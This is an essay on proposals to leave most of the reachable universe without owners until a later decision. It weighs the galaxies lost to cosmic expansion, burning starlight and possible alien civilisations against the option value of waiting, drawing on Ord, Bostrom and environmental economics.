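# Reserving unallocated portions of the universe for later decision

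## What is reserved, and what a reserve leaves open

Nearly all the matter and energy that people could ever reach lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns any of it. A few philosophers and forecasters have begun to argue about how humanity should share out space. Some of them would give owners only to a first portion, perhaps the planets and asteroids around the Sun or a tenth of everything within reach, and set the rest aside. The first allocation is the portion that gets owners at the start, and the reserve is the part that an agreement leaves without owners until a later decision.

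Space today comes close to fitting that description. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory there, but it contains no procedure for deciding who should eventually get what. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, thinks the working rule is reasonably likely to be "seizers keepers", under which whichever country or company takes a resource first keeps it indefinitely (*How to Make the Future Better*, 2025). Under a reserve, by contrast, people would have promised one another to decide later, and somebody would have to uphold that promise in the meantime.

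### The sizes at stake

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a craft or signal that leaves today can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years. The reachable universe within it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can now observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The distance depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the acceleration continues forever, and Ord notes that this is not settled science. It also applies only to travel at light speed. A craft moving at a tenth of that speed would get a tenth as far in every direction, and so reach a thousandth of the matter.

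Ord compares regions by the power of their starlight, which is a fair stand-in for what a civilisation could do with them.

| Region | Stars | Power of its starlight | The solar system's share of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | all of it |
| Milky Way | about 100 billion | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 1 part in 100 billion |
| Reachable universe | 10²¹ to 10²³ | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts | 1 part in 100 billion billion |

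An agreement that gave owners to the solar system only would therefore hold back practically everything. Even one that handed out the entire Milky Way would leave 99.9999999% of the reachable universe's power in reserve. (Other writers use slightly different totals, and some count 10 billion reachable galaxies where Ord counts 20 billion. A factor of two disappears in numbers like these.)

The solar system is a tiny fraction of the whole, but it would still be a far larger first share than anything anyone has ever owned. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts. Divided equally among eight billion people, its output would give each of them around 4,000 times the power that all of humanity now controls. Ord puts humanity's current total at 12 trillion watts. Nobody could collect all of the Sun's output soon, or perhaps ever.

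*If the stars were given out today* uses a crude thought experiment to show how much the size of the pool matters. It divides the stars in proportion to people's present wealth. If the pool is the Milky Way, a star costs about $4,500, and people worth less than $10,000 get 0.16 of a star each on average. If the pool is the whole reachable universe, one dollar buys 4.4 million stars, and the same rule gives those people about 3% of a Milky Way each. Someone who objects to dividing the nearby stars by wealth may object less when the pool is billions of times larger, while someone who cares about how much good the stars could do may object much more.

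### Reaching, holding, owning and using

Words like "settling" and "claiming" conflate four acts that an agreement can treat separately. Suppose a star ten light-years away has two rocky planets and an asteroid belt.

Reaching a star system means getting a craft there, even if the craft only flies past and takes pictures. If the system is about ten light years away, the trip takes about ten years at 99% of light speed. Holding the system means keeping something there that can shut others out. Owning it means having a right to it that other people recognise, and that the owner can sell or leave to their children. Using it means putting its matter and energy to some purpose, for instance by mining the asteroids or running computers on the starlight.

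Suppose an agreement postpones only the ownership of a star system. Spacecraft arrive, an automated caretaker guards the system, and companies mine its asteroid belt under licence and pay rent into a common fund. Nobody holds title to the star, so nobody can sell it, and a later decision can still give it to anyone.

Now suppose the agreement postpones only use. A family on Earth owns the star and its machines guard it, but no one may use the asteroids for two centuries. The family is like a landowner whose council has frozen all building.

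Postponing only the right to hold a region is stranger, though it makes sense. Someone already owns the region, and survey craft and licensed miners come and go, but nobody, including the owner, may station anything there that could keep others out. The owner therefore depends entirely on the agreement for protection.

A ban on launching craft to a star system also prevents anyone from holding or using it, because both require something on site. Ownership would still be possible, since a government or treaty body could grant title to the star without sending anything there.

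Strictly, a reserve postpones only the third act, and much of the disagreement between proposals is about what happens to the other three. Forethought suggests that new space laws could make both travel beyond the solar system and claims to resources there conditional on international agreement, or could allow such travel only where inspectors have verified that its purpose is scientific. That would postpone nearly everything except exploration. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which the same organisation published a year later, would let settlement go ahead under supervision. Every craft leaving the solar system would carry an AI that remains the dominant power in any resulting colony and enforces a short universal code. The design is mainly meant to stop settlers from seizing other people's systems or doing galaxy-wide harm, and the essay treats the division of property as a separate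 matter. The same AIs could in principle look after a system that has no owner yet. The holder of a reserve is whoever has legal or practical charge of it in the meantime, whether a machine, a government or a treaty body.

The separations would be harder to maintain in practice than to define. A company that has mined the asteroid belt for a century will be reluctant to leave. And if star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than conquering it, a holder who decides to stay may effectively own the system.

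### Wilderness, bans and permanent divisions

A reserve held for later decision differs from a nature reserve, though both could be untouched galaxies for a very long time. A nature reserve is never allocated to anyone, whereas a reserve of this kind leaves its allocation open. The distinction matters because Forethought lists how many star systems to leave as nature reserves among the questions it cannot yet answer. People who open a reserve in a thousand years may decide to make half of it a nature reserve. If their ancestors had made it all a nature reserve at the start, they would have to break a promise to do anything else with it.

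A reserve also differs from a permanent division by distance, such as the one in *Stratified Utopia*. There, the resources near Earth go to everyday values (family, parties, the sites that religions hold sacred) and the distant galaxies go to "exotic" ones, such as making the total wellbeing in the universe as large as possible. Those galaxies would also lie empty for billions of years because they are so far away, but their use would already be decided, whereas a reserve leaves that decision for later.

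A general ban on space activity would go further than a reserve needs to by stopping satellites, telescopes and Moon bases, but less far by leaving open whether anyone may ever own anything in space. Most proposals for a reserve would allow a busy economy around the Sun. Forethought worries about space partly because almost all resources lie beyond the solar system. Its separate worry is that a single country or company could use the resources inside the solar system, including up to a billion times the energy of the sunlight that falls on Earth, to permanently outgrow everyone else without fighting. A reserve that begins at the edge of the solar system addresses only the first worry.

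### Why the question has come up now

Cheaper rockets are part of the reason people now discuss the ownership of galaxies as a practical matter. Over four decades the cost of putting a kilogram into space fell from roughly $50,000 to less than $1,500, according to *Space governance*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2015 the United States also passed a law that grants its citizens and companies property rights in space resources. But neither change puts other stars within reach, and people take the question seriously mainly because AI might do the work of getting there.

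*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out the argument in most detail. AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. If this continues until the two are about equal, technology could advance by a century's worth in under ten years. Robots would then replace human workers in factories, removing the main limit on industrial growth, and output might double every few years or even every few months. Industry would spread beyond Earth, and soon afterwards somebody could launch uncrewed probes able to copy themselves and settle a distant star system.

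Accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed, one for every galaxy on MacAskill and Moorhouse's count, would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. Such probes would reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that star systems are defence-dominant, they expect the first division to be locked in, meaning that later generations could not in practice undo it.

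The energy figure covers speeding up but not slowing down. Ord treats braking at the far end as a major engineering problem, since the craft must carry the fuel for it and becomes much heavier, and he warns that collisions with interstellar dust become far more dangerous at such speeds. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw asteroid, let alone one that still works after millions of years in transit. These problems don't show that the probes are impossible, but they do mean that "less than a minute" is a lower bound, perhaps far below the true figure.

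The most confident writers expect advanced AI soon. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a scenario for managing the technology by international agreement, says that companies will probably build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who thought space development plausible within this century should now think it plausible within two decades. These forecasts build on one another, so the later steps depend on all the earlier ones.

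Even if the dates are very uncertain, there is a case for taking up the question early, because Forethought expects perhaps a few years between the moment when people in power realise that large-scale settlement is coming and the settlement itself. Those people barely discuss it now, presumably because they think very rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. 80,000 Hours points out that a single burst of launches might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, so the important choices come at launch, even though probes would take tens of billions of years to reach the last galaxies. The same guide suggests that countries may find it easier to agree about the far future than about next decade's asteroid mining, since no government expects to profit from the far future, but it concedes that the record does not clearly support this.

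A more basic objection appears in *On owning galaxies*, where a sceptic finds it absurd to expect that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies. The sceptic attributes this expectation to a lack of imagination and sees no reason why today's property rights should survive such a large upheaval. If the sceptic is right, plans for dividing up the stars are pointless, and so are plans for postponing the division, since a reserve also needs people or institutions that keep their agreements. But a reserve requires less than a full division, because only one rule has to hold (nobody takes this yet) rather than billions of separate titles.

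### The proposals, and what they trade against each other

The mildest idea comes from 80,000 Hours, which raises the possibility of a period of reflection before humanity starts down a path that would be hard to reverse. Forethought would delay large-scale extraction and settlement, and its proposed condition on extrasolar claims would in effect reserve everything beyond the solar system until countries agree. According to a critic, the team behind AI 2040 has floated releasing resources in portions, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. The critic objects to any future in which present wealth turns into permanent holdings in space. In *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the critic would allocate the first 1,000 light-years now and let a future contest or civic process assign each later shell of the same thickness.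 The critic also likes that people could correct the mistakes of one round before the next.

All of them favor delay for its option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Later generations may understand ethics better, or may include kinds of beings that have no say today.

Waiting also has a physical downside. The expansion of space carries about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, roughly one part in five billion of the reachable volume, and the remaining stars burn their fuel with nobody using the light. There is also some chance each year that someone seizes the reserve or that the agreement behind it collapses. No one has a good estimate of that chance. If it were, for illustration, one in a thousand, a century of waiting would bring a nearly 10% chance of losing the whole reserve, while expansion would remove only about one part in fifty million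 of the reachable universe. If the real numbers are anything like these, the lost galaxies are no reason to hurry, and the main concern is whether anyone can keep the reserve from being taken while people deliberate.

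## What is lost while regions of space go unused

A reserve shrinks even if everybody respects it, because space keeps expanding and stars keep burning. If other civilisations exist, they may also settle parts of the reserve first. Simple arithmetic gives a rough rate for each loss, and all are slow by human standards.

### How expansion puts galaxies out of reach

The space between distant galaxies is stretching, so cosmologists often measure distance on a map that leaves out the stretching. On this map every galaxy stays roughly where it is today, but light slows down. A beam that leaves Earth now crosses one light-year of the map in its first year. Once space has stretched to twice its present size, the beam crosses only half a light-year of the map per year, and after another doubling, a quarter.

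The standard model of cosmology treats dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, as constant. On that assumption, Ord calculates that lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. Each doubling halves the beam's rate of progress, so the total distance it covers is finite however long it travels. If lengths doubled at that pace from today onwards, the total would be 17.3 billion light-years. The actual total is 16.5 billion, because space is currently stretching a little faster than it will in the long run.

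As a formula, the reachable radius at time t is

r(t) = c ∫ dt′ / a(t′), with the integral running from t into the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light and a is the size of space relative to today. Someone who waits a year gives up the first year of the journey. Since a equals 1 today, that year is worth exactly one light-year.

A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so if the radius of the reachable universe shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion each year, its volume shrinks by about three times that fraction, or one part in 5.5 billion. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, that is a loss of about 3.6 galaxies a year. Ord gives "about 3", partly because his count was 17.5 billion before he rounded it up.

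| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 part in 5.5 million | 3,600 |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,500 (0.02%) | 3.6 million |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 360 million |

The losses become large only over timescales that no institution has ever had to plan for. Ord puts them at about 20% after a billion years and 80% after ten billion. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain, which is the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies that gravity keeps expansion from ever separating. A reserve made up only of the rest of the Milky Way would lose nothing to expansion.

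Slower craft can reach fewer galaxies, but a given delay reduces that number by almost the same fraction as it does for faster craft. This holds down to about 2% of light speed, below which the local arrangement of galaxies starts to matter.

The first galaxies to become unreachable are those that would take the longest to reach. Settlers who left today at light speed could get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99% of them within 100 billion. A delay of about 50 million years loses the outermost 1%, which settlers leaving today would need at least 100 billion years to reach. The smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years, so some stars would still be shining there by then, but the galaxies would be much dimmer than they are now.

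Light from a galaxy keeps arriving at Earth long after the galaxy has gone out of reach, so these losses would not be visible from here. Telescope pictures of very distant galaxies, such as the Hubble Deep Field, mostly show places nobody can reach any more, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

Some people may care only about places that can stay in touch with home, for instance because they value a shared culture. Their boundary is nearer, because a craft can return or send back a message only from within 8.2 billion light-years, a region with about 2 billion galaxies. That region shrinks by the same share each year.

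### If dark energy is weakening

All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, and since 2024 there has been some evidence that it doesn't. The evidence comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Galaxies have a slightly preferred spacing, today about 500 million light-years. By measuring how large this spacing looks at different distances, astronomers can work out how fast space was expanding at different times.

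In March 2025 the DESI team published an analysis of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. The data alone disagreed only mildly with constant dark energy, at 2.3 sigma, according to volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report. Sigma measures how surprising a result would be if the standard model were right, and physicists usually claim a discovery at five. Adding data on radiation left over from the early universe raised the figure to 3.1. Adding data on supernovae (exploding stars) put it between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which supernova catalogue the team used.

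The weak point in the evidence for changing dark energy is that it depends on the choice of supernova catalogue. According to *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025), the preference for changing dark energy comes almost entirely from one set of nearby supernovae. A later review, *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), also reports that the evidence weakens considerably with some catalogues. Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee of the Tata Institute in India compared another catalogue with the DESI distances and found that they fit together badly. Most of the signal faded once they allowed for the mismatch, according to *Иллюзия новой физики* on the Russian news site mosregtoday.ru. A 2026 result also moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026).

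The question is still open, though. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey, published in November 2026, don't quite fit the standard model either. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. DESI's full five-year analysis, with 47 million galaxies and quasars, should appear in 2027.

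If dark energy changes, the effect on a reserve depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Constant dark energy has a w of exactly −1. The DESI data favour a w that is above −1 today and was lower in the past, which would mean that dark energy is weakening. Ord explains that if w settled anywhere between −1 and −1/3, expansion would still accelerate and the losses would be roughly similar. If w rose above −1/3 and stayed there, the acceleration would end and no galaxy would be out of reach forever.

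The reachable radius has a limit only if the integral in its formula is finite, as *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* sets out. In a universe where matter alone governs the expansion, space stretches ever more slowly, the integral grows without limit, and a traveller with enough time can reach any point.

Suppose that w is −0.8 today and rises by 0.8 each time cosmic distances grow by their present length. It would pass −1/3 in roughly 8 billion years, when distances were about 1.6 times as large as now. In that case, galaxies that become unreachable this century under the standard model would still be reachable, but by a slower route. However, cosmologists chose this simple rule for w to describe the past, and nobody knows whether it will hold for another 8 billion years. *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) extrapolates the trend to a distant future in which matter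 dominates again, and some of its fits leave it uncertain whether expansion is accelerating even now.

Other outcomes would be worse than the standard one. If w stayed below −1, expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms in what cosmologists call the Big Rip, leaving much less time to use anything. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that expansion reverses and the universe collapses in a Big Crunch. *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons* explains that travel would then be limited because light would have only a finite time in which to travel. One part in 5.5 billion a year is the best available estimate, but it is too high if the DESI trend is real and continues without a collapse.

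### Starlight that nobody uses

Stars in a reserve keep shining whether or not anyone collects the light. The Milky Way radiates 4 × 10³⁷ watts, which by E = mc² means it loses about 1.4 × 10²⁸ kilograms a year, some 2,300 times the mass of the Earth. If the galaxy has 100 billion stars and the average star has half the mass of the Sun, as Ord estimates, this is about one part in seven trillion of the stars' mass each year.

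That tiny share applies only to a civilisation that can turn any matter into energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its whole life. The yearly loss is a much larger share of that smaller stock of energy.

| What people can do with a star | The stock that burning uses up | Share used up each year |
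|---|---|---|
| Collect its light | All the light the stars will ever give off | 1 part in 5 billion |
| Fuse its hydrogen in reactors | All the hydrogen in the stars | 1 part in 35 billion |
| Turn its mass into energy | All the mass of the stars | 1 part in 7 trillion |

(The middle row assumes that stars are 70% hydrogen and that fusion turns 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy, which means that the Milky Way fuses about one Sun's mass of hydrogen a year.)

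In the first row, burning and expansion cause about equal losses. The figure for burning is crude, because it divides the total by today's brightness, and much of today's light comes from a few large stars that die young. Small stars will burn for trillions of years, and gas will keep forming new stars. In the third row, the loss from burning is less than a thousandth of the loss from expansion.

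Nobody knows which row will apply, but stars are an inefficient way to get energy out of matter. According to Ord, matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, around 80 times the share a star gives off in its lifetime. If people learn to do something like that on a large scale, the starlight lost in the meantime will hardly matter.

Matter is also lost to black holes. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in black holes. If a galaxy forms about one solar mass of new stars a year, as they assume, three or four times as much mass goes into black holes as its starlight carries away. People might still recover some energy from the black holes, but they could no longer build anything out of the matter.

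Because space is expanding, a delay in departure also causes a longer delay in arrival. A light-speed craft leaving now would take nearly 30 billion years to reach a galaxy at the median distance in the reachable universe, and space would stretch about fivefold in that time. A craft that left one year later would arrive about five years later. But the stars in that galaxy will have burned for nearly 30 billion more years by then, so most of the light from distant galaxies is lost with or without a reserve.

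### Whether a colder universe is worth waiting for

Sandberg and colleagues, by contrast, think a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible should secure its matter and then do almost nothing for a very long time. They call this aestivation, the summer counterpart of hibernation, and suggest it might explain why nobody has seen any aliens.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid much of this energy use by running steps that they can later undo, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The coldest place to release the resulting heat is the faint radiation that fills space. It is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero today, and expansion will cool it until it reaches its minimum temperature about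 1.4 trillion years from now. By then a joule would be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. Turning the mass of the Earth into energy then would allow more computing than turning the mass of the whole observable universe into energy today.

The practical gain may be much smaller. Below about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, and further cooling might not help. Space will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when the gain would be around 300-million-fold. That would still far exceed any loss from waiting.

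Even if the argument is right, it supports only part of what a reserve does. Matter that nobody has secured drifts away, so the aestivating civilisation has to spread before it goes dormant. In the example of the star ten light-years away, it would still reach and hold the system, and would postpone only using it.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the gain from waiting for the sky to cool is mostly an illusion. A computer runs short of places to put disorder, and the sky is only one such place. An engine running between a large hot object and a large cold one can clean up the computer's faulty bits and move the disorder into the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can clean depends on how far apart the two temperatures were at the start, not on the temperature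 of the sky, so the work can be done now as well as in a trillion years.

The universe is full of hot things next to cold things, so a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting for the universe to cool before it had taken control of all the matter it could get and let it settle to one temperature. Even then it could wall off some of the background radiation and use it as a fresh cold object. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is, if anything, one more reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

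Bennett and colleagues' model is simple and leaves out some effects of expansion, as they acknowledge, but the core of their reply seems right. It also implies that stars in a reserve, by radiating hot light into cold space, use up the kind of temperature difference that Bennett and colleagues would put to work. The burning is therefore still a loss even if the universe gets colder, though by the figures above it is slow.

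### Other civilisations

The third way to lose a galaxy is for aliens to settle it. Nobody has seen any sign of aliens, so estimates of this risk come from models. The best known is the "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021).

Humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. If life has to get through several very unlikely steps to reach something like humanity, the chance that it has done so grows steeply with time. With six such steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many stars will far outlive the Sun, so on this reasoning more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three such steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

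Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline for new civilisations to appear. They suppose that some civilisations spread fast, visibly change the regions they take, and prevent new ones from arising there. Once these civilisations have filled the universe, no new ones can appear, so anyone who finds an empty sky has to be early.

The model requires three numbers: how many hard steps there are, how often expanding civilisations are born, and how fast they spread. Earth's history suggests between 3 and 12 hard steps. The birth rate is estimated by assuming that humanity's date is typical for a civilisation about to start expanding. The empty sky suggests that civilisations spread fast, because a slow one would appear as a large patch that looks different from its surroundings, while a fast one would arrive soon after it became visible. Ord calculates that a civilisation spreading at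 half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to Earth when astronomers here could first see it.

These inputs imply that spreading civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants could meet one of these civilisations 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

This would shrink a reserve far more than any plausible delay would. Instead of 20 billion galaxies, people could hope for between one in 700 and one in 200,000 of them. The galaxies lost to expansion each year lie at the very edge of the reachable universe, and on this model neighbours would have reached nearly all of them first.

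Delay would then also lose territory to neighbours. Suppose that rivals approach from all sides at the same speed as people could expand, and that the two frontiers would meet after T years if people left now. Each year of waiting lets the rivals advance a year's travel unopposed. The two sides then split the remaining gap, so people lose half a year's travel from a radius of T years' travel, or about 3/(2T) of the volume. With Hanson and colleagues' range for T, the yearly loss is between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion, which is 4 to 40 times the rate of loss to cosmic expansion. Waiting a thousand years would lose at most one part in 130,000, and waiting a million years at most 0.75%. Sending probes early under some kind of caretaker could avoid most of this loss without anyone owning the galaxies they reached.

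All of this rests on two pieces of data, the date humans appeared and the absence of any visible aliens. If planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, perhaps because flares strip away their atmospheres, humans may not be early and the puzzle largely disappears. Hanson and colleagues answer that life could arise in many kinds of places without these problems, such as ocean worlds. That is possible, but nobody has found life beyond Earth.

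The apparent emptiness of the sky may also be weaker evidence about rival civilisations than it seems. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), machines might spread without the galaxy-sized engineering that astronomers could spot from far away. Ord describes how a civilisation could deliberately hide its expansion by delaying visible work in each galaxy until the light from that work could no longer reveal it. In either case, astronomers could not infer from the sky how fast rival civilisations expand, and some could be closer than the model suggests.

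Whether it is bad to lose a galaxy to aliens depends on what they do with it and on whose lives count. Someone who values good lives wherever they are lived has no reason to mind if the aliens are kind and fill the galaxy with flourishing people of their own, but anyone who wants human descendants or human values to shape the future has much stronger reason to mind.

### A small share of an enormous number

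The same loss can be described as one part in 5.5 billion, which sounds negligible, or as three galaxies, which sounds catastrophic. The best-known description of the second kind is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many people unused stars could support. *Astronomical Waste* assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups around the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might do 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain does perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. For each century that nobody settles it, 10³⁸ possible lives go unlived, or about 10²⁹ a second. If simulated people don't count, and an average star supports only ten billion biological ones, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

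Many readers expect this to be an argument for haste, and Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. A delay costs a sliver of the future, but a disaster that ends humanity costs all of it. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he calculates that cutting the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's later figures make the trade more generous still, since 1% of the reachable universe takes about 50 million years to slip away. (The phrase has drifted since. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* points out, writers often use it for the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

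The same reasoning applies to a reserve. Suppose people would otherwise have an even chance of dividing the universe well. A thousand-year reserve would be worth the galaxies lost if it raised that chance from 50% to 50.00001%. This estimate leaves out the risk that somebody seizes the reserve in the meantime, which any serious calculation of how long to wait has to include.

This works whether people count totals or shares. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible, so losing three galaxies matters to them in full. But the benefit of a better decision is spread across all the galaxies. The loss and the benefit both grow with the size of the universe, so the comparison depends only on shares.

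The absolute size of the loss matters when it is compared with something that doesn't grow. Three galaxies have about 300 billion stars between them. On Bostrom's cautious figure, they have room for 3 × 10²¹ people at a time, nearly 400 billion times as many as are alive today. Total utilitarians choosing between a year of extra comfort for everybody now living and launching a year earlier would have to choose the earlier launch. Better technology doesn't reduce the absolute loss. A civilisation that can turn mass into energy has a larger stock of usable energy, so it loses a smaller share to starlight each year, but the same amount of light escapes.

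Many people don't count this way. Some think additional lives add less and less value, so that a universe with ten billion flourishing galaxies is hardly better than one with five billion. For them, a loss of 0.02% over a million years is close to nothing. The loss also matters little to someone who sees the reserve as a common inheritance and mainly wants everyone to get a fair share, because expansion shrinks all the shares together. Anyone who discounts the future at a steady 1% a year will care about neither number, because at that rate even a benefit only 10,000 years away counts for almost nothing. Bostrom argues that his conclusion holds under slight discounting, and also if only part of what matters adds up across lives.

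Delay could be worst on a person-affecting view, which holds that what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, and that it is no loss if possible people are never born. Bostrom points out that people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the resources of space if medicine becomes able to stop ageing. This view gives a reason to want that technology soon, because a person who dies before it arrives misses all of those resources, not one part in 5.5 billion. But that is a reason to hurry with medicine, and perhaps with settling the solar system, which most reserves would leave open. Settling other galaxies could wait, since even at light speed the nearest large one is more than two million years away.

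## What waiting can gain

A delay is pointless if it doesn't lead to a better decision, even when waiting loses almost nothing. Economists studying forests and wetlands developed a theory of when delay improves a decision, and much of it also applies to galaxies. The main difference is that a government waiting for information about a forest usually makes the final decision itself, while the final decision about a reserve may fall to people born centuries after its founders.

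### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied how a government should decide whether to develop a tract of wild land when it can't undo the development and doesn't yet know how much people will value the wild land later. Governments often face this problem. Analysts used to use an average guess for the unknown benefit and pick whichever option came out ahead. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he had done this too. This method overlooks an advantage of leaving the land wild this year, which is that the government can look at new evidence next year and choose again.

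Fisher writes the gain from keeping the choice open as

option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

where W is the later benefit of land that is still wild, D is the later benefit of developed land, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Someone who waits finds out the truth, takes the better option, and so gets the average of the best outcomes. Someone who decides at once has to take the option with the better average. The difference is never negative, because a person who has waited can always ignore the news and do what they would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

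Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, corrected how people had read this quantity. It is the value of information to a government that hasn't yet developed the land when the information arrives, and it can be larger than the information's value to the decision as a whole. If the government does best to develop at once, later news is worth nothing to it, though the formula may still give a positive figure. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) found a similar gain in business. A firm that can't recover the cost of a factory may do better to wait a year and see which way prices move, even if the factory looks profitable on average today. Fisher proves that the two ideas are formally the same, and adds that the firm gains nothing by waiting unless it learns something in the meantime.

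### Two rules for dividing the universe

Suppose two rules for sharing out the reachable universe are equally likely to be right. One gives equal shares to everybody now alive, and the other keeps most shares for people who come later. The future is worth 100 under the right rule and 40 under the wrong one.

People get an average of 70 if they choose today, whichever rule they pick, and 100 if they wait until they know the answer. The option value of waiting is therefore 30.

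They may still pick the wrong rule after waiting to think about it. If they pick the right one with probability q, the average outcome is 40 + 60q.

| Chance of picking the right rule after waiting | Average outcome | Gain over deciding now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 0 |
| 60% | 76 | 6 |
| 75% | 85 | 15 |
| 90% | 94 | 24 |
| 100% | 100 | 30 |

Waiting does harm if it leaves people with less than a 50% chance of choosing the right rule, which could happen if propaganda or fashion misled them. Above 50%, even a tiny improvement outweighs the loss of the galaxies that expansion carries out of reach in a century. The risk of losing the whole reserve raises the required chance much more. If that risk were nearly 10% over a century, as in the earlier illustration, and a seized reserve were worth nothing, people would have to choose the right rule about 62% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile.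 If a seized reserve were worth 40, the same as a wrong division, 55% would be enough.

The gain from waiting also depends on how sure people already are. Someone who is 90% confident in one rule expects 94 from acting today, so perfect knowledge would add only 6. Advice that is right three times in four would add nothing, because even if it went against their rule, they should still think the rule 75% likely to be right. People with firm views about who should own space therefore have little reason, by their own estimate, to wait for further reflection.

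People could also divide half the universe by each rule today. If value adds up from galaxy to galaxy, that gives them 70 for certain, which is no better on average than choosing one rule. But if half a universe under the right rule achieves most of what anyone cares about, the mixture might be worth 90, and waiting would gain at most 10. Hanemann similarly noted that some conclusions about option value change when a government can develop part of a piece of land.

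### Whether space fits the theory

The example assumes that nobody can undo a division, that people learn something by waiting, and that whoever finally decides acts on what they have learned. Arrow and Fisher could take the third assumption for granted because their government decides both times. It can't be taken for granted with a reserve, which leads to the most serious objection below.

Allocating star systems could plausibly be irreversible. If they are easier to defend than to attack, owners who have settled one will be very hard to move, and settlers in different systems would be so far apart that they could hardly agree on a new division. Still, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argue in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher did not oppose every irreversible step. In their model, a government should go ahead at once if its gains in the meantime exceed the probability of regretting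 the step times the size of the regret. Under this test, the case for allocating space early depends on distance. People could use the planets and asteroids within decades, so dividing the solar system early has a large immediate benefit. Launching towards a remote galaxy a century early gains only one more century of use there, out of billions of years.

Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could never recover, but it may allow warming it can never reverse. With a reserve, the irreversible harms of waiting are that galaxies move out of reach and that someone may seize the reserve.

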